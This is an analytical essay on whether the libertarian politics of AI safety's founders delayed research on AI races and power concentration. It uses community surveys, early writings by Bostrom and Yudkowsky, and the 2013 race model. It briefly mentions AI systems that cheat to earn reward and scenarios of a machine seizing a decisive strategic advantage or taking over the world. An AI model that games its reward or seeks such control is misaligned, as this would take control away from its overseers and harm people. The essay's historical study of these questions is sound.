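# The Emergence of AI Governance Research, 2016–2018, as a Test of Whether Founders' Politics Shaped AI Safety

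## The explanation under test and what would count against it

AI safety is research, mainly technical, on keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. AI governance is research on the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use it. AI safety took form in the early 2000s around a few people who thought that machines might one day far exceed human intelligence. The two best known are Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) begins the field's history with these two and connects their arguments to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five engineering problems, including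 systems that cheat to earn their reward and systems that are hard for people to supervise.

Between 2015 and 2018, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, New York University and the AI company OpenAI began to study arms races, concentrated power and the conduct of companies. Some critics say the field of AI safety had neglected these subjects until then because its founders were libertarians and transhumanists (people who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits, such as ageing). If the critics are right, people with other politics should have introduced these subjects.

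The dispute concerns two threats, misalignment and power concentration. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its designers or users did not intend. Elon Musk's example is a machine told to pick strawberries, which keeps improving itself until it has turned the Earth's whole surface into strawberry fields. Power concentration here means that a person, company or state uses AI to gain control over others, who cannot check or reverse it. This can happen even when the AI does exactly what its owner wants, because the danger comes from the owner. A race dynamic, in which developers or states cut safety to stay ahead of rivals, makes both threats worse, since hurried developers test less and nobody can hold a clear winner to account.

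Some developers now name the two threats together. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a text in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ranks a takeover by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's alongside an illegitimate seizure of power by "a group of humans", including Anthropic's own staff. Specialists have not always given the two threats equal weight. Many of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) still named takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, though the interviewer found more dissent than expected.

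The founders Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active in Extropianism in the 1990s. Globaia's summary of the critics' case describes it as a libertarian variant of transhumanism whose followers wanted free individuals and free markets, not governments, to steer the future. The critics argue that someone with that outlook will worry a great deal about disobedient machines and little about powerful companies. The general claim, that a field studies the problems it does because of its members' politics, is the political-composition explanation.

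### What the critics wrote

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) came close to saying this outright in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Chiang compared the imagined strawberry machine to a technology start-up because it grows exponentially, wipes out its competitors and acts without permission, an attitude Chiang called "Ayn Randian libertarianism". On this account, technologists had unconsciously projected their own business culture onto machines. Chiang considered but dropped the more cynical theory that the warnings were a deliberate distraction, because Mark Zuckerberg would have gained from such a distraction and yet was complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were probably genuine, but that working out how to make an AI friendly was "simply more fun to think about than the problem of industry regulation". Chiang worried far more about the power of Google,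 Facebook and Amazon.

The essay is limited as evidence in two ways. The people in it are Musk, Bill Gates and Silicon Valley technologists at large, and it does not mention Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Also, "more fun" explains the choice by taste rather than politics, so a socialist who liked puzzles might make the same choice.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance proves nothing about the future. Fusion power plants resemble stars, he argued, but nobody concludes from this that fusion plants are impossible. That is a fair answer to anyone who uses the projection argument to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't address why researchers chose their topics. People can have political reasons for studying a real danger, so the political-composition explanation could be true whether or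 not misalignment is a serious threat.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years inside the movement and worked on AI safety there, supplied the genealogy in 2024. Their acronym TESCREAL strings together seven overlapping ideologies:

- transhumanism;
- Extropianism;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will bring a rupture in history;
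- cosmism, which looks forward to posthuman life spreading through space;
- Rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong;
- effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good;
- longtermism, which gives effects on the far future priority over present concerns.

Gebru and Torres set out to explain the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, the ideals behind that race descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and the resulting systems "centralize power" while the language of safety helps their makers escape accountability. Torres went further in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a conversation with the editor Justin Hendrix (2024), saying that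 the field of AI safety came directly out of the TESCREAL movement and that a "more libertarian strain" in transhumanism and effective altruism had influenced the AGI race.

This is a theory of why people build AGI, and it needs an extra step to explain why safety researchers neglected power. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. The bundle of seven ideologies is hard to treat as a single cause here because it covers both a market-minded Extropian of 1996 and an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities. We would need to know which of the seven kept power off the agenda. Torres also grants that many employees of the AI companies reject these ideologies or have never noticed their own closeness to them, so a founder's ideas may persist among people who don't share the founder's politics.

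*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how that might happen. It appeared beside Gebru and Torres's paper in a special issue of the journal First Monday, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. Ahmed and colleagues treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four places where it renews itself: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe a typical recruit as a computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, joins a forum, picks a career on the forum's advice and ends up at a company building language models.

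That is good material on founder influence, the lasting effect of a field's first members on its topics, methods, hiring and values. There is less in it about politics, because the study covers social, intellectual and organisational practices rather than how people vote. It also covers a later period. Ahmed told Hendrix that the work began in 2022, when the community was receiving large sums from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. By then the Oxford and Cambridge groups were several years old.

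The claim that libertarian founders kept power off the agenda combines several sources. The libertarianism and the neglect of regulation come from Chiang, the intellectual lineage from Gebru and Torres, and the account of how the ideas spread from Ahmed and colleagues. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute in New York, had made a related complaint in 2016. Later writers have combined these parts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) joins the two 2024 papers and adds an explanation of how ideology affects research topics. It argues that the companies' safety frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that evaluations shape which research can win funding and publication. It includes governance researchers in its list of the community's members.

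In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give the most specific account of how a topic gets left out. They describe a path to catastrophe that runs from human rights violations to the erosion of democracy, then to failed coordination, and finally to an inability to deal with existential threats. They consider this path about as plausible as misalignment and think longtermists neglect it because long causal chains are hard to model. They acknowledge that showing this bias would take empirical research. They add that longtermism suits Silicon Valley's ideology, but the bias they describe is one of method, so a left-wing modeller could have it too.

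### A strong version and a weak one

The composite explanation can mean two things. The strong version is that the founders' politics determined which problems the field studied, and kept AI races and concentrated power off its agenda for as long as people with those politics ran it. The weak version is that their politics only influenced which problems researchers emphasized and which remedies they preferred. Researchers might study power, but worry more about a rival state than about Google, and consider voluntary agreements among developers before antitrust law.

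Testing the strong version requires separating insiders from newcomers. An insider worked on, published on or funded work on advanced-AI risk before 2016, and a newcomer first did so in 2016 or later. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since someone who started in November 2015 counts as an insider because of a few weeks' work. If the strong version is true, four things should follow.

1. Before 2016 the founders wrote little or nothing about races and concentrated power.
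2. Newcomers whose politics differed from the founders' started the new groups.
3. Insiders did not move. Those who had worked on the goals of machines carried on doing so.
4. Wherever the politics of a group stayed the same, its topics stayed the same too.

These do not carry equal weight. The fourth almost restates the strong version, so a clear failure there would refute it. If a group keeps its politics and takes up the topic of power anyway, its politics did not fix its topics. The third is nearly as important. One insider who dabbles in governance for a summer is weak evidence against the claim, but several who give it years of work or large sums of money, with no change in their politics, would refute it.

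How much a failure of the first prediction counts against the explanation depends on how much the founders wrote. A single page about arms races would weaken the strong version, while a detailed analysis would refute it. The second prediction can fail without counting heavily against the explanation, since an insider may found an institute and let newcomers set its agenda.

A defender could dodge all this by saying that any insider who changed topic must have changed politics first. That could be true in a given case, but the evidence for it would have to predate the change of topic and be independent of it, because otherwise the explanation could never fail.

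Libertarians have their own reason to fear concentrated power, at least in the hands of a state, so a founder's early paper on the subject might be a product of libertarian politics. Such a paper would still count against the critics' strong version of the explanation, in which those politics led to neglect, but it would not show that politics had no influence.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that AI safety broadened in response to its critics. The critiques they cite date from 2023 to 2025, so their account may explain the recent broadening but cannot explain the first one, which was over by 2018.

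The weak version is harder to disprove because it is consistent with the field studying almost anything. It would lose support if two groups with different politics studied the same topic and arrived at the same remedies. If left-leaning critics and effective altruists both studied AI companies, and only the critics proposed breaking them up, that would support the weak version.

### Updating, exit and entry

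A field's topics can change because its members alter what they work on (updating), because some members leave (exit) or because new people join (entry). A little arithmetic separates the three. Let p0 and p1 be the shares of the field working on governance at an earlier and a later date. Let s be the share of the later field made up of stayers, people present at both dates. Let q0 and q1 be the shares of those stayers working on governance at each date, and n the share of newcomers who do. Then

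p1 − p0 = s(q1 − q0) + s(q0 − p0) + (1 − s)(n − p0)

The first term is updating, the second is exit, and the third is entry. The exit term is positive when the people who left were less likely than average to work on governance, and it is zero when everybody stays.

In an invented field of 20 people, 2 work on governance, so p0 is 10 per cent. The field then grows to 50. All 20 original members stay, and 6 of them now work on governance, as do 15 of the 30 newcomers. The governance share has risen by 32 points, to 42 per cent (21 of 50). Stayers make up 0.4 of the later field and their governance share rose by 20 points, so updating contributes 8 points. Newcomers make up 0.6 and their governance share is 40 points above p0, so entry contributes the other 24.

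Three quarters of the change came from entry, but this does not yet show that the critics are right, because part of the result comes from growth. If the stayers had moved as far as the newcomers, with half of them working on governance, updating would have contributed 16 points and entry would still have contributed 24, because there were more newcomers.

The formula also leaves out who recruited whom. Suppose one of the 20 insiders changes her mind, raises money and recruits the 15 governance newcomers. Her change of mind counts for 2 points and her recruits count for 24, even though none of them would have joined without her. So for real groups, who founded and funded them matters a good deal.

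The entry term does not show whether politics mattered. Suppose 24 of the 30 newcomers share the founders' politics and 6 do not. The entry term is 24 points in both of the following cases. In the first, 12 of the 24 and 3 of the 6 work on governance, so the rate is one half in both groups and politics made no difference. In the second, all 6 dissenters but only 9 of the other 24 work on governance, so politics mattered, though even the like-minded newcomers, at 37.5 per cent, are far above the original 10 per cent.

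The shares also depend on how AI safety is defined. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines it broadly enough to include organisational processes and governance standards. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a narrower description by Ahmed and colleagues, in which practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". The entry term is larger under the broad definition, which counts the New York critics of corporate power as newcomers to AI safety, than under the narrow one, which treats them as outsiders who never joined. Under either definition, the field of 2015 was too small and too loosely bounded for exact shares, so the formula is most useful as a guide to which facts to look for.

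Research on other sciences gives some idea of what to expect. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived on. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, while others published roughly 8 per cent more. Much of the extra work came from scientists new to the subfield, drew on a different literature and was unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the scientists who died had held the editorships or grant-committee seats that would have let them shut out rivals directly, so outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them while they were alive.

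So newcomers can redirect a field in which party politics plays no visible part. The finding also makes the AI case a little odd, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were alive and active in their institutes between 2016 and 2018. On the life-science pattern, people with new questions should have stayed away or worked elsewhere. If newcomers joined the founders' institutes, the most likely reason is that the founders, or people close to them, invited them.

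## The politics of the early AI risk community in its own surveys

The founders' libertarianism could have shaped the field in two ways. Many people in the field might have shared it, or the few who did might have controlled the money and the jobs. The evidence on the first possibility is unusually good because Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who replied to Chiang, surveyed the readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. He surveyed them in 2009 and again, on a larger scale, from 2011, and every survey had a question about politics.

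Alexander received 166 survey responses in 2009. *Survey Results* (2009) records only 138 readable political answers, because some people refused every label and sent manifestos instead. Those 138 respondents included 62 libertarians (45 per cent), 53 liberals, 17 socialists and 6 conservatives. *Libertarians, Liberals and Conservatives, Oh My!* (Goodman, 2013) put libertarians at 7 per cent of the American public. The critics are therefore right that the group was exceptionally libertarian, but liberals and socialists together outnumbered libertarians by 70 to 62.

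The libertarian share then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. The table combines the 2009 figures with those in *2011 Survey Results*, *2012 Survey Results* and the surveys that followed.

| Survey | Respondents | Libertarians | Share as published | Share of those who gave a political answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 62 | 45% | 44.9% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 352 | 32.3% | 33.4% |
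| 2012 | 1,195 | 359 | 30.3% | 31.1% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 437 | 26.7% | 27.4% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 379 | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | different categories | – | – |

The last column is included because the published percentages have different bases. In 2009 Alexander left out people with no readable answer, while the percentages for 2011 to 2014 include people who skipped the question. On the 2009 basis, the drop between the first two surveys is 11.5 points, rather than the 12.7 calculated from the published figures. That is still about three fifths of the total decline to 2014.

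The 2016 survey had a longer list of political labels. In a breakdown of 1,515 respondents by label, 190 were libertarians (12.5 per cent) and 245 were left-libertarians (16.2 per cent). On a similar long list in the 2014 survey, the shares were 10.9 and 12.8 per cent, so the 2016 figures do not show a collapse since 2014.

The wording of these surveys affected their results considerably. In Alexander's 2012 survey, the libertarian share was 30.3 per cent on the standard question but 23.5 per cent on an alternative that offered "progressive" and "other". The 2011 form gave Scandinavia as its example of socialism, which probably attracted some Europeans who would otherwise have called themselves liberals, or libertarians in the left-wing sense. The respondents were also volunteers, and Alexander knew people whose lives revolved around the community but who had never taken the survey. It is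 fairly certain that the libertarian share fell between 2009 and 2011, but not by how much, since even with random samples the margin of error would put the true fall anywhere between about 3 and 20 points.

### Conversion or new arrivals

Either libertarians changed their minds between 2009 and 2011 or people with other politics arrived. Changes in political labels, like changes in research topics, can be broken down into updating, exit and entry.

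Suppose the 138 people who gave a political answer in 2009 were the only ones present at both dates. If all of them had returned in 2011, they would have made up 13 per cent of the 1,053 people who chose a label that year. Even if none of them was still a libertarian, their conversion would have lowered the overall libertarian share by only 5.9 points (0.131 × 44.9). New arrivals would have to account for the other 5.6 points of the decline.

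The 2009 survey missed many readers, so that argument does not prove that newcomers caused much of the fall in the libertarian share. In 2011, 302 respondents (27.7 per cent) said they had been around since the days of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote before LessWrong existed. With a group that large, veterans changing their minds could in principle explain the entire fall, but only if the libertarian share among them had dropped from 45 per cent to about 3 per cent in two and a half years.

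People do change political labels, though rarely on that scale. The organisers of the effective altruism movement's survey traced some of their 2022 respondents in 2024. Of the 228 who had put themselves on the left, 61 had moved to the centre left and one had become a libertarian. Of those in the centre, 85 per cent had stayed there.

There is also direct evidence against mass conversion. In the comments on *2011 Survey Results*, a reader reanalysed 822 of the responses and reported that people who had been in the community longer were more likely to be libertarians and less likely to be socialists. If the veterans were at least as libertarian as the average respondent in 2011, conversion explains at most 3.2 of the 11.5 points lost (0.277 × 11.5), and new arrivals explain at least 8.3, or nearly three quarters. The estimate assumes that veterans who skipped the 2009 survey had the same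 politics as those who took it, which nobody can now confirm.

Most of the change came from an increase in socialists, who went from 17 to 290 respondents and from 12 to 28 per cent of those who chose a label. The liberal share fell slightly. The commenter guessed that Overcoming Bias had been a fairly libertarian blog whose old readers kept their views, and that the later arrivals included more people from outside the United States. The surveys give no evidence that libertarians left in significant numbers. There were almost six times as many of them in 2011 as in 2009, but the total number of respondents grew faster.

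Many newcomers found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, one of the founders. It had brought in 18 per cent of respondents in the 2011 survey and 24 per cent in 2013. Yudkowsky's politics, whatever they were, did not stop people with different politics from joining through his work.

### Libertarianism and the fear of AI

In the same reanalysis, committed members of the community were more libertarian than casual ones and more likely to name unfriendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for what is now called misaligned AI, as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. These results at first seem to support the critics. The commenter measured commitment by combining time spent in the community, karma (points awarded by other users) and how much of Yudkowsky's long series of essays a person had read.

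The two results differed when the commenter looked at each measure separately. The link with libertarianism came almost entirely from time in the community and was not statistically significant for karma or reading. The link with fear of AI remained when the commenter used only karma and reading. So the people who had read and contributed the most were more worried about AI, but these data don't show that they were more libertarian. If libertarian politics had produced the worry, one would expect the two to be more closely linked. However, a correlation among forum readers can't establish what motivated the founders.

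Many of the libertarians may also have differed from those the critics had in mind. In 2012, 476 respondents reported scores from the Political Compass, an online quiz that rates economic and social views separately from −10 to 10. They averaged −5 on the social scale, which is strongly anti-authoritarian, and −2.4 on the economic scale, which is left of centre. In 2014 respondents rated several policies from 1 to 5. Taxes averaged 3.1 and the minimum wage 3.2, with scores above 3 favouring an increase. A basic income averaged 3.9. Only 26 respondents were registered with the US Libertarian Party, compared with 221 with the Democrats. A minority wanted much less government, but a typical reader in 2014 had no obvious ideological reason to ignore the power of large companies.

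The question closest to the dispute itself comes from the 2016 survey, whose results appeared that May. Respondents were asked to pick their two biggest worries if machines ended almost all employment. The most common choice, with 1,066 picks, was that the rich would take all the resources and leave everyone else poor or starving. The worry that machines would have no need of people and would let them starve or dispose of them received 416. The published percentages, 34.7 and 13.6, are shares of everyone in the survey, including those who skipped the question. The two worries made up 42 and 16 per cent of the picks recorded.

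This question was about jobs, which steered people towards economic answers. In the same survey, 17 per cent chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill over 90 per cent of humanity by 2100, and 9 per cent chose economic or political collapse. Still, readers would hardly have answered the jobs question as they did if they could not see concentrated power as a danger. The fear was already common among them in early 2016, but no research programme addressed it.

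### The founders and their donors

A forum's readers do not decide what an institute studies, so the politics of the founders and their funders could have mattered even if most readers disagreed with them. Only 43 of the 1,090 respondents to the 2011 survey worked in AI, and fewer than one in five named unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most.

Yudkowsky fits the critics' description better than Bostrom does. He has described his politics as broadly libertarian. He also did more than anyone to discourage political argument on LessWrong, beginning with the 2007 essay *Politics Is the Mind-Killer*, which warned that party loyalties damage people's reasoning and advised writers to avoid political examples where possible. This norm suggests another reason a community might neglect power, since even socialists would avoid the subject if they thought it bad manners to discuss politics.

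Bostrom's politics are harder to place. He and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in a 2005 history of transhumanism Bostrom described it as a home for transhumanists from across the political spectrum. The movement's left wing included James Hughes, a sociologist who became the association's executive director. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes argued that democratic governments should regulate enhancement technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, regardless of ability to pay. He and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies the same year.

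We can infer little about someone's view of the state from the word "transhumanist", which covers both Hughes and the Extropians. Anyone who blames transhumanism for the neglect of corporate power has to explain why Hughes's version did not correct that neglect. The reason may be that his version had less funding.

The critics' case is strongest on funding. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, gave more than a million dollars to Yudkowsky's institute, starting in the mid-2000s. Thiel was openly libertarian, and in *The Education of a Libertarian*, an essay the Cato Institute published in 2009, he wrote that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. An institute that depended on such a donor might well have avoided proposals to regulate technology companies, whether or not anyone told it to.

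Thiel was not the only source of funds. In 2012, 961 LessWrong respondents said how much they had given over the year to Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. *2012 Survey Results* gives an average of $309, or roughly $297,000 in total. At least three quarters of those who answered gave nothing, so a small number of large donors supplied nearly all of the money, and their politics are unknown. Thiel's gifts show that a libertarian helped pay for the early work, but showing that his politics decided its subject would require evidence that he asked for particular research or that staff held back for fear of losing his support.

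### The later surveys and the question of timing

After its earlier decline, the libertarian share on LessWrong rose again. *2022 Survey Results* puts it at 33.9 per cent, though only 186 people took part. In 2023, with 558 respondents, it was 25.2 per cent, much the same as in 2014. AI governance grew into an established line of research between 2014 and 2023, which is hard to explain if the readership's politics determined what the field studied.

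Effective altruism may be the more relevant population by then, since it supplied much of the field's money and staff. It overlapped with LessWrong, where 28 per cent of respondents called themselves effective altruists in 2014, but it was further to the left. Of those who answered the movement's 2024 survey, 70 per cent were left or centre left, 7 per cent libertarian and 4.5 per cent on the right. The libertarian share was higher in the movement's earliest surveys, but by 2024 it had barely changed for several years. A defender of the political-composition explanation could reasonably say that effective altruists were the newcomers with different politics whom the theory requires.

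The dates weaken that argument but do not rule it out. The political mix of LessWrong's readers changed most sharply between 2009 and 2011, and by the end of 2014 about three quarters of survey respondents who stated their politics were not libertarians. Most of the new governance groups date from 2016 or later. If the change in readers had directly shaped the field's topics, the effect should have appeared sooner.

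Its effect could have been delayed. In 2011 the average respondent was 27 and 43 per cent were students, so a socialist undergraduate who discovered the site that year might have been finishing a doctorate in 2016. If so, the founders and early staff of the governance groups should include left-leaning recruits from after 2009, and those recruits, rather than the older insiders who hired them, should have put power on the agenda.

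## What the founders had written about races and concentrated power before 2016

Before 2016, the founders wrote more about arms races and concentrated power than the critics suggest. If libertarian politics had kept these subjects off the agenda, we would expect to find little about either. In 2004 Yudkowsky was already discussing programmers who might use AI to take over the world, and in 2013 Bostrom and two colleagues published a mathematical model of an AI race. But these subjects were a small part of the field's work, and the founders wrote far more about governments than about companies.

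### Programmers, world governments and dictators

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a machine far more intelligent than people should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agreed. One of his reasons for the design was to stop programmers from deciding the future for everyone else, which is a danger of concentrated power rather than misalignment. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He counted it as taking over the world if they adjusted the running machine because they disliked where it was heading, and as taking over the world by proxy if they told it to follow the people they considered wisest. They could switch the machine off and try another design, but only about three times, because people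 who keep trying until the result suits them have chosen the result.

Yudkowsky applied the rule to his own politics. He wrote that he had once been a stricter libertarian and was no longer sure. A libertarian-leaning reader objected that the machine might let a majority coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that he would not write libertarianism, or even a bill of rights, into the design, because that too would impose his views on humanity. He repeated the point in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), which gives libertarianism and socialism as examples of favourite ideas programmers must leave out.

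Other parts of the 2004 essay fit the critics' account better. Yudkowsky thought that arguing about which goals the machine should have was "easy, fun, and distracting" while nobody knew how to give it any particular goal. He also expected companies and universities to destroy the world by accident. He worried more about well-meaning young researchers with venture capital than about terrorists, because the researchers were more likely to build the machine first and the outcome would be just as bad. He did not consider that the researchers' investors might end up in charge.

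Bostrom wrote about concentrated power as a possible remedy as well as a danger. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to fend off every threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. Any of them could solve problems that rival powers cannot, such as dangerous arms races. A singleton set up in advance could also stop one state, elite group or individual from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources.

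Bostrom was just as direct about the risk of a bad singleton. When a single state goes bad, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to other countries. None of these protections exists under a bad singleton, and surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. Bostrom still thought a singleton of some kind was more likely than not to form eventually. His 2002 list of existential risks had already included a repressive global regime alongside flawed superintelligence, and the forum post *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms* repeats that list with additions.

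Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković also asked Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist at George Mason University, to write a chapter on totalitarianism for their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Caplan, Econlib, 2005). In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan considered whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. He argued that such regimes had been short-lived largely because of succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao. A regime could try to shield its future leaders from foreign influence, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so Caplan thought any movement towards one was the greatest political danger. He thought the greatest technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem. The summary of the chapter in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*,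 a page by the effective altruist career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, mentions surveillance, control of behaviour and longer-lived leaders.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. On Econlib (2008) he added that, of all the dangers in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. He thought exaggerated fears of doomsday might become the excuse for a world government.

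### States in a race

Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI down. Others had replied that regulation would fail because countries would compete to avoid it, just as attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009), a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, examined how far the nuclear comparison holds.

Shulman and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, who soon joined Bostrom's institute, developed the argument in an extended abstract for a later paper (Shulman and Armstrong 2011). They assumed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If countries reached an intelligence explosion at similar intervals, or even a few months apart, the leader could be many generations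 of technology ahead before a rival got there, and might safely disarm even a nuclear power. Each government would therefore have a strong reason to hurry, since the winner would get most of the benefits while an accident would threaten everyone.

A treaty on AI would bring greater benefits than a nuclear one but be harder to enforce, since AI research needs no rare materials or conspicuous facilities. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers across whole countries, and a state that cheated successfully might become too strong to punish. Shulman and Armstrong suggested a monopoly of force as a way out of the race. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive lead, those powers might use it to enforce safety rules on everybody else. Citing Caplan, they also warned that a national monopoly might become permanent totalitarianism, but they gave more weight to accidental extinction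 because it would prevent future generations from existing.

The first reader to comment on the abstract asked whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too, and mentioned IBM.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the fullest treatment of races. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

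A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and the stronger one has a lead of 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the weaker team can win by dropping its own safety just below 0.2, which gives it nearly a 20 per cent chance of a success it values at 1. If it holds back, it gets nothing it values. So it cuts its safety, and the leader has to respond. This continues until the leader's safety equals its lead of 0.3, where the weaker team could win only by abandoning all precautions and causing a certain disaster. The chance of disaster is then 0.7.

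In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. Halving the enmity to 0.5 would raise safety to 0.6 and reduce the chance of disaster to 0.4, because the weaker team would then have something to gain from letting a careful rival win.

Those results are for a known lead. The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table gives this average under three assumptions about what the teams know, using the paper's formulas with a maximum capability of 2.

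| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Surprisingly, the risk rises with information. In the first row, neither team knows how good it is, so each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also adds a percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, and that loss of half a point cancels the gain. Since neither team benefits from reducing safety, both choose complete safety.

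If each team learns its own capability, a team that finds it is weak, at 0.5, knows that it will probably lose if it is careful, and in equilibrium it lowers its safety to 0.25. A strong team has no such reason to cut safety, but it was already at complete safety, so it can't offset the weak team's cut by going higher. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, their precautions depend on the gap between them, and even two very capable teams will cut back if they can see that they are close together.

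The ranking of the last two columns can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. The race can then be safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 0.67 when capabilities are public and 0.78 when they are private. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, though teams can hardly arrange that.

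In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competition causes the disaster and cooperation prevents it. They recommended building trust between "nations and groups", sharing technology and merging rival projects. These recommendations fit poorly with the claim that their politics made them trust free competition.

However, the model doesn't cover what the winner does next. A team that builds a safe AI and then rules everyone else forever counts as a success. *Racing to the Precipice* is a detailed analysis of races by insiders, but it includes the losers' fear of being ruled by a rival only as part of enmity, which it treats as something to reduce because it raises the risk. Merging teams also reduces the risk in most situations, but it leaves power in fewer hands.

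### Superintelligence and the lists of questions

Bostrom brought the two subjects together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder could be a government or a company, but for most of the book Bostrom was concerned with a machine that gains such an advantage for itself. He turned to rivalry between human projects near the end, in a chapter on strategy that drew on the race model.

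That chapter's case for collaboration deals with power more carefully than the model did. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, sets out the argument. Rivals should agree early to share the benefits, while none of them knows who is likely to win, but at that stage few people take the project seriously enough to negotiate. An international project might have to be almost totally isolated to be secure. Collaboration beforehand also need not produce a united world afterwards. A fierce race might end with one winner in control of everything, while collaboration might leave several powers in place.

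In the meantime, Bostrom suggested that developers follow the common good principle, building superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. More concretely, he suggested that companies promise to distribute profits above some very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, to everyone. So he had considered that a company might grow that rich, but his remedy was voluntary and left the company's decisions to its owners.

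Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute and later a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, tried to interest more people in such questions. In *AI risk & opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) asked, among many other things, how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and how to ensure that a team building a friendly AI keeps its altruistic intentions. Yudkowsky had raised the second concern in 2004.

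He posted a list of research projects on "superintelligence strategy" in 2014. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a January 2015 workshop on futures with many competing powers, refers readers to it. Grace and Muehlhauser's *Project guide* described one project in detail, a catalogue of the concrete ways a highly capable AI might gain influence over world affairs, so the party gaining power was again the machine.

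### What a libertarian ought to fear

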